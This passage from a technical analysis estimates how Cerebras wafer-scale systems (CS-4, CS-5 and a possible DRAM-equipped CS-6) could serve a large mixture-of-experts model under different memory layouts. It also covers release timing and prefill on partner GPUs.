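| Time per token, one user | Whole-wafer layout | Regional layout |
|---|---|---|
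| Reading weights from DRAM | 91 µs | 1,405 µs |
| Exchanges between cores | 223 µs | 57 µs |
| Crossings between wafers, 2 µs each | 12 µs | 12 µs |
| Total | 326 µs | 1,474 µs |
| Tokens per second | 3,100 | 680 |

Communication reduces the whole-wafer layout's advantage from more than 15 times to less than five. Even so, the choice of layout could determine whether the CS-6 runs K3 faster or slower than the CS-4, which Chieng estimates runs models of this size at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second. Speculative decoding would raise both estimates, and the CS-6 would probably need it to match the CS-5, for which Cerebras is targeting up to 5,000 tokens per second on the largest models.

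Spreading a layer over the whole wafer also cuts its experts into very small pieces. According to *DeepStack*, DRAM is most efficient when it reads a full row of a bank, about 2 KB. A wafer with banks as small as Raptor's would have about 93,000 of them. One K3 expert is 17.5 MB, so each bank would hold only about 190 bytes of it.

A Raptor bank takes about 12 nanoseconds to deliver 190 bytes. But with the DRAM timings in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a bank can switch rows only once every 30 nanoseconds, so reading the experts would take about 2.5 times as long. For one user this adds only 27 microseconds per token, because most of the 136 GB lies in parts of the model that the DRAM can read in long runs. On a busy server, experts make up most of the data, so the slowdown would be more serious.

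The software could store each expert on a sixteenth of the banks to make the reads longer. A token's 16 experts would then rarely spread evenly over the 16 groups of banks. If the model chose experts at random, about four times in five at least one group would hold three or more of them, and the other groups would have to wait for it. The regional layout doesn't have this problem, because each bank in a region would hold about 2.9 KB of every expert in that region's layer.

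### Weights in DRAM and KV caches in SRAM

The simplest way to use both memories is to put the weights in DRAM and the caches in SRAM. Six wafers have 264 GB of SRAM. If it held only caches, it could fit 72 requests of 256,000 tokens each, or 18 at K3's maximum of about one million. d-Matrix's example of 64 users with a million tokens each would need more than three times as much SRAM.

Large batches cause a different problem, because a batch with more users uses more of the experts. The next table uses the whole-wafer layout and assumes that tokens are routed to experts at random. Each wafer works on a different group of requests, so six groups can be in progress at once.

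| Requests in each group | Requests in total | Weights read per step | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 136 GB | 3,100 | 18,000 |
| 8 | 48 | 304 GB | 2,300 | 110,000 |
| 32 | 192 | 744 GB | 1,400 | 260,000 |
| 128 | 768 | 1,412 GB | 850 | 650,000 |

These are upper limits because they leave out the short reads and the extra communication for larger groups. Contexts also have to be short enough for the caches to fit in SRAM. With 192 requests, there is room for an average of about 99,000 tokens each, slightly more than the median Xie and colleagues found for coding tools. With 768 requests, the average falls to about 25,000.

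A real machine would probably fall well short of these limits. A rack of Raptor cards would have nearly five times the bandwidth assumed here for one wafer, but d-Matrix projects only 785 tokens per second for each of 32 users on K3.

A better arrangement would also use SRAM to hold the weights that every token needs. These take up 110 GB, or about 18 GB per wafer, so the DRAM would deliver only the 26 GB of experts chosen for each token. With the same communication delays, a single user would get about 3,900 tokens per second in the whole-wafer layout and 2,650 in the regional one. The choice of layout would matter much less, and Cerebras could keep its present kind of pipeline without being slower than the CS-4.

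This would leave 154 GB of SRAM for caches, enough for only 42 requests of 256,000 tokens. Any further caches would have to go into DRAM.

### KV caches in DRAM and weights in SRAM

If SRAM held K3's weights and DRAM held the rest of its data, K3 would run about as fast as it does now and could serve far more users. But the weights alone would fill the SRAM of 36 wafers, and keeping each layer whole, with two on a wafer, would take 47. That is only 20% fewer than the present 59, so this arrangement can't produce the tenfold reduction that Cerebras promises.

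Stacked DRAM helps with long contexts. A wafer with Raptor's density of DRAM could hold one layer's caches for about 3,200 requests of 256,000 tokens, 17 times as many as K3's present layout allows. Reading one such cache from DRAM would take about 0.1 microseconds if it were spread over the whole wafer, or 2.4 microseconds for all 24 full-attention layers. Nvidia's combination of LPUs and GPUs divides a model in much the same way, but across separate chips.

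The software would still have to spread the caches evenly across the wafer. If it assigned each request to a fixed part, a few long requests could overload some parts while others sat idle. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* cites measurements from real services in which the longest requests were about ten times the average length. It proposes Helios, a design that cuts each cache into blocks of tokens and distributes the blocks over all its processing units.

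Each unit in Helios computes attention over its own tokens and passes on the result, along with the sum of its attention scores. The units put these sums on a common scale, and the final answer is the average of the partial results weighted by the scaled sums. This gives exactly the same answer as computing attention in one place, but it requires another exchange between units. The paper reports that Helios is on average 3.25 times as fast as existing GPU and near-memory designs.

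Newer models may suit DRAM caches even better. In K3.1 Pro, the sparse-attention layers select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token, according to Raschka. If each position still takes up 576 bytes, a layer reads 1.2 MB for a 256,000-token request, plus whatever it reads to make the selection, compared with 151 MB in K3. The cache then needs capacity much more than bandwidth. The selected positions may be scattered, though, and 576 bytes is much less than a full DRAM row.

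### Copying data into SRAM before the cores need it

Cerebras could also keep everything in DRAM and copy each layer into SRAM shortly before the cores reach it. Two K3 layers take up about 34 GB, so a wafer has room to work on one while the next arrives. But the machine would have to copy all 896 experts in each layer, including those that no token uses. Copying K3's nearly 1.6 TB takes just over a millisecond at 1,500 TB/s, which limits each user to about 960 tokens per second.

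This wastes most of the bandwidth when serving one user, since a token needs only 136 GB of those weights, but very little when serving hundreds, who together need nearly all the experts anyway. The DRAM could also read each layer in long, regular runs, which avoids the problem of tiny pieces. The remaining SRAM, about 10 GB per wafer, would hold few caches, so long contexts would again need DRAM.

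Copying ahead can't raise the DRAM's maximum bandwidth. Liu and colleagues found that more SRAM speeds up decode by letting cores fetch data earlier, but that the gains shrink once the DRAM is busy all the time. What SRAM can do is hide the delay between a request for data and its arrival. *DeepStack* gives the rule for how much buffer space this takes:

usable bandwidth ≤ buffer size ÷ delay

If the delay were 100 nanoseconds, a wafer would need 150 MB of buffers, about 0.3% of its SRAM, to use all 1,500 TB/s of bandwidth. Buffer space can be a serious constraint for smaller chips with stacked DRAM, but Cerebras's wafers already have far more SRAM than this.

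A more selective version would copy only data that the machine is certain to use, which for each K3 layer is about 1.2 GB of weights that every token needs. In the whole-wafer layout, the DRAM could deliver these weights while the cores exchanged results for the previous layer, so a single user would get nearly the same speed as if the weights stayed in SRAM permanently. The caches could then use most of the SRAM.

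The DRAM would have to serve several kinds of data at once, however. Liu and colleagues warn that a bank loses time when cores alternate between data in different rows, for example when one reads weights while another writes results. In their simulations, placing data to suit these access patterns reduced the overhead by up to 80.7%. Copying data ahead of time also can't cover the experts in K3 or the cache positions in K3.1 Pro, because the model selects them just before using them.

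## The order of the CS-4, CS-5 and CS-6, and the role of partner GPUs

The CS-5 will come before the CS-6. It is due in 2027 and will have a new wafer. In the meantime, Cerebras has started pairing its wafers with other companies' processors, which do part of the work.

### The CS-4 and its reusable rack

The CS-4 of August 2026 is essentially a faster CS-3 in a new rack. Doubling the clock roughly doubled the speed for each user, but each wafer still holds 44 GB, so a rack of three holds 132 GB.

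ServeTheHome reports that the CS-4 is six times better than the CS-3 on most measures of throughput and bandwidth, while Gear Live reports three times the compute per rack. Both can be right, because the CS-4 has three wafers, each twice as fast as the single wafer in a CS-3, but Xie and colleagues report that a rack used to hold two CS-3s.

Cerebras also claims up to ten times as many tokens per watt. The wafer accounts for little of that, because doubling its speed raised its power from 23 kilowatts to between 42 and 45, so the work done per watt rose by 10% at most. The claim probably includes the gain from moving prefill to GPUs, which Cerebras later measured at five times, but that still leaves a factor of nearly two unexplained.

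Cerebras intends to keep the rack, Nexus, for later generations. The front half supplies the power, and the back half holds up to three "backpacks", each containing one wafer with its own voltage converters, cooling and network connections. Technicians can install the front half first and add the backpacks on site. Valves let them disconnect a backpack without draining the water, and the rack's shared pipes and fibres stay in place. The Futurum Group analyst's note *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* cites Cerebras's estimate that installation now takes hours instead of days.

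Most of the parts that have to match the wafer are in the backpack, so for a new wafer Cerebras mainly needs a new backpack. The network module is separate, and Xie and colleagues point out that Cerebras can replace it to adopt a new networking standard without redesigning the chassis. This design should also suit the CS-6, because the DRAM would sit inside the backpack with the wafer. But the rack's power and water supplies are limited, and a wafer that needed far more of either could force Cerebras to change the rest of the system. It is also unclear whether customers will be able to put CS-5 backpacks into racks they bought with the CS-4.

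### The CS-5's targets

The CS-5 will use the WSE-5, Cerebras's first new wafer design since 2024 (there is no WSE-4). 网易's *Cerebras电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November call with analysts, quotes Feldman as saying that Cerebras sent the finished design to the factory on 15 June. The chips have since come back and are running models in a test chassis. The report adds that production should start in early summer 2027 on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and that the CS-5 should have twice the performance of the CS-4.

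| | CS-4 | CS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per user, gpt-oss-120b | More than 4,400, reported by Cerebras | Up to 10,000, target |
| Tokens per second per user, largest models | 1,000 to more than 2,000 (Chieng); near 4,000 (Xie and colleagues) | Up to 5,000, target |
| Tokens per second per megawatt, largest models | Not stated | 3 million, target |
| Process | 5 nanometres | 5 nanometres, according to 网易 |
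| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | Not stated |

The manufacturing process matters because it largely determines how much SRAM fits on the wafer. Cerebras didn't name the process in its August post, and the 5-nanometre figure is the outlet's paraphrase, so it could be wrong. If it is right, the memory cells will be no smaller than today's, and Cerebras could add much more SRAM only by including fewer cores. The CS-5 would then probably have about 44 GB per wafer, and most of its extra speed would have to come from better cores, a faster clock or better software.

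The 10,000-token target also applies to Gemma 4 31B. It is about three times the speed NVIDIA reports for its Groq racks on that model, but Cerebras hasn't given a context length for its target.

The target for the largest models is more demanding. 5,000 tokens per second allows 200 microseconds per token. Passing data between Kimi K3's 59 wafers at the CS-4's speed would take about 140 of those, leaving about 60 for 93 layers. That is about 0.65 microseconds per layer, which is probably too short for even one exchange of results across a wafer. Speculative decoding would help a great deal. It roughly tripled K3's speed in vLLM's tests on GPUs, and with three tokens per pass the CS-5 would have nearly 5 microseconds for each layer. Faster links between wafers would also help.

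The target of 3 million tokens per second per megawatt is hard to reach with 44 GB of memory per wafer. If CS-5 wafers use as much power as the CS-4's, the 59 wafers for K3 need about 2.5 megawatts and would have to produce about 7.7 million tokens per second, or 5,000 for each of about 1,500 users. The users' caches would fit only if the average context were at most about 32,000 tokens, a third of the median that SemiAnalysis found for coding tools. With contexts of 256,000 tokens, the 185 requests that fit would produce about an eighth of the target. Slower output for each user wouldn't help, because reaching the same total would take more users, each with a cache. Cerebras may be assuming a smaller model or shorter contexts, or it may be counting prompt tokens as well as output.

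### Can the CS-5 run a model with 50 trillion weights?

Cerebras says it designed the CS-5's architecture to support models with more than 50 trillion weights "while maintaining interactive speeds". With four bits per weight and 44 GB per wafer, the weights alone would need:

50 trillion × 0.5 bytes ÷ 44 GB ≈ 570 wafers

Those wafers would fill 190 racks and draw about 25 megawatts. At the estimated parts cost of $450,000 per wafer, they would cost around $260 million. OpenAI could afford that, since its order is large enough for about 17,000 wafers.

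A bigger problem is the size of each layer. If a model of 50 trillion weights had 93 layers, as K3 does, each layer would take up 269 GB and need more than six wafers. Since the links between wafers are probably too slow for Cerebras to split layers, the model would need about 570 smaller layers instead. Each token would spend more than a millisecond travelling between wafers, which would limit the speed to fewer than 900 tokens per second without speculative decoding. That is still fast enough for a conversation, so the claim could be true of a model built to suit Cerebras's wafers. The claim is less convincing for a model with fewer, larger layers, unless the CS-5 has much better links.

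A single layer of stacked DRAM at HB3DM's density would add about 304 GB to a wafer, enough to hold one of those 269 GB model layers. The model's 93 layers would then need 93 wafers instead of 570.

Memory may already affect how customers use the current machines. OpenAI runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware, and Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to limit the context there to 256,000 tokens, instead of the full million, to save cache memory. On the November call, Feldman denied rumours that Cerebras couldn't support OpenAI's newer Astra model, and said its systems could run models of that size and larger.

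### When the CS-6 might arrive

Cerebras hasn't given a date for the CS-6, and its past releases don't follow a regular schedule. The table uses announcement dates, except for the CS-5, where it uses the planned start of production.

| System | Date | Months since the previous system | Wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-1 | August 2019 (wafer) | – | First design |
| CS-2 | April 2021 | 20 | New |
| CS-3 | March 2024 | 35 | New |
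| CS-4 | August 2026 | 29 | Same silicon as the CS-3 |
| CS-5 | Early summer 2027 | About 10 | New |
| CS-6 | Not stated | Unknown | New, with DRAM |

The short gap between the CS-4 and CS-5 is a little misleading, because Cerebras developed the WSE-5 while it was still preparing the CS-4. The gaps between successive new wafer designs are 20, 35 and about 39 months. Another gap of average length would put the CS-6 at about the start of 2030.

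Cerebras plans to move faster than that, and says Nexus will let it double the speed of token generation every year "for the next several years". If each doubling needs a new system, the CS-6 would arrive in mid-2028. The WSE-5 needs about a year to go from finished design to production. If the CS-6's wafer takes as long, Cerebras would have to finish designing it by about mid-2027.

The DRAM makes that optimistic. d-Matrix expects to need more than two years to go from its test chip with stacked DRAM to its first racks. If Cerebras had a bonded test wafer today and needed as long, the CS-6 would be ready in early 2029. So 2028 looks possible, but 2029 or later seems more likely. All of these dates are inferences.

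The nearer systems show no clear sign of delay. In August, Gear Live reported that CS-4 shipments would begin that quarter. On 13 November, the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 reported that the CS-4 was about to enter volume production (*发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%*, 2026). Both reports could be true if Cerebras shipped a few early machines first. The company says the WSE-5 is ahead of schedule.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company's hardware sales fell to $68.9 million in the third quarter, from $96.8 million a year earlier, while revenue from cloud and other services rose by 265% to $141.9 million. Cerebras puts many of its machines into its own cloud, so lower hardware sales don't mean it built fewer machines. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) said its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold during the year.

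Data-centre delays have put Cerebras behind on the capacity it promised OpenAI, and it expects to catch up in the second half of 2027. According to 网易, either company can cancel capacity that is at least 90 days late, but Cerebras estimates that less than 5% of the total is at risk this year. Feldman blamed a wait for land, power and buildings, and said Cerebras had all the materials it needed. If that is right, getting more tokens from each megawatt would help in the short term, but producing wafers faster wouldn't help much.

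### How partner GPUs take over prefill

Disaggregated inference, with prefill on another company's processors, is Cerebras's main way of doing that. Cerebras has announced three such partnerships this year.

| Announced | Prefill | Decode | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Amazon's Trainium | CS-3 | AWS had early access in November |
| July 2026 | AMD's Instinct GPUs | CS-3 | In production by November |
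| December 2026 | Nvidia's GB300 racks | CS-3 | First customer deployments under way |
| December 2026 | Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks | CS-4 and CS-5 | Planned for 2027 |

Amazon (2026) promised in March that its cloud division, AWS, would offer the service within "the next couple of months". In July, AMD (2026) said Cerebras would put AMD's Helios racks in its data centres, with the joint service due in the second half of the year. The joint service started on schedule, at least with some AMD GPUs. Talpade (2026) reported in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* on 17 November that it was running in Cerebras's cloud, and listed AWS among the partners with early access to the technology. Cerebras plans to expand the service to hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027.

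The agreement with Nvidia followed on 1 December. Peddie (2026) notes in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* that the two companies once promoted rival approaches to AI computing. In their design, Nvidia's Dynamo software sends each prompt to the GPUs, which process it and build the KV cache. Cerebras's KV Portal software then copies the cache to the wafers over Ethernet, writing it directly into the receiving machine's memory, and the wafers generate the answer. Nvidia says the service will reach Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year.

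GeekRadar warns that a congested network could cancel some of the gain. The transfer happens only once per prompt, though, and can be fairly quick. A K3 request of 256,000 tokens has a 3.6 GB cache, which takes 36 milliseconds to send over a single 800-gigabit link.

The best evidence for the benefit comes from the AMD deployment. On 14 November, Cerebras switched on disaggregation for a public gpt-oss-120b service and measured five times as much throughput per megawatt as with CS-3 systems alone, with no loss of speed for users. This matches AMD and Cerebras's July prediction, although that was for a different model, Kimi K2.6, with Helios racks. The measurement covers one service over a few hours, and the companies haven't published a comparable result with Nvidia's GPUs.

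If Cerebras counted only output tokens, the fivefold gain implies that the wafers had been spending at least 80% of their time on prefill, and more if the megawatts include the GPUs' power. In DeepSeek's GPU deployment, by contrast, decode needed ten times as many machines as prefill. Wafers decode so quickly that they spend more time processing long prompts than generating output.

### What stays on the wafer

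Disaggregation doesn't reduce the memory that decode needs for weights and KV caches, so K3 would still need 59 wafers. It can even make memory scarcer, because wafers that produce five times as many tokens at the same speed per user must hold caches for five times as many users at once. Cerebras evidently had enough room for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights take about 60 GB at four bits each. With K3 and long contexts, the caches could fill the wafers well before the gain reached five times. The CS-6's DRAM would therefore become more useful as prefill on GPUs improved.

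Another objection to disaggregation, made by Xie and colleagues, is that an operator has to choose the ratio of prefill to decode machines when ordering them, although the workload will change over the five or more years the machines are in use. Nvidia answers that operators can move its GPUs between prefill and other work. The wafers are less flexible, but they can also do prefill if demand for decode falls.

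The partnerships also expose Cerebras to the memory shortage. Feldman told analysts that the shortage was an opportunity for Cerebras because its wafers use no HBM. But each GB300 rack contains about 20 TB of HBM, so a service that relies on them for prefill can grow only as fast as Cerebras and its partners can get the racks.

Nvidia and Cerebras are also exploring NVLink Fusion and Nvidia's MGX racks, which d-Matrix has already adopted for Raptor. It isn't clear how this would fit with Nexus, since MGX is a different rack design. A wafer would also need much better connections at its edges to use NVLink's full speed.

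Faster links would make it easier to keep the KV caches in the GPUs' memory during decode as well. Nvidia already does this with its own LPUs, and Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras claims to support it. But the wafers would have to send data to the GPUs and wait for a reply at every layer that uses those caches. For K3's 24 full-attention layers, at the CS-4's 3 microseconds each way through the network, this would add 144 microseconds per token, plus the time the GPUs take to read the caches. That would be tolerable at 1,000 tokens per second but would take up most of the time available at 5,000. It would also save few wafers, because K3's weights would still need 47 of the present 59.
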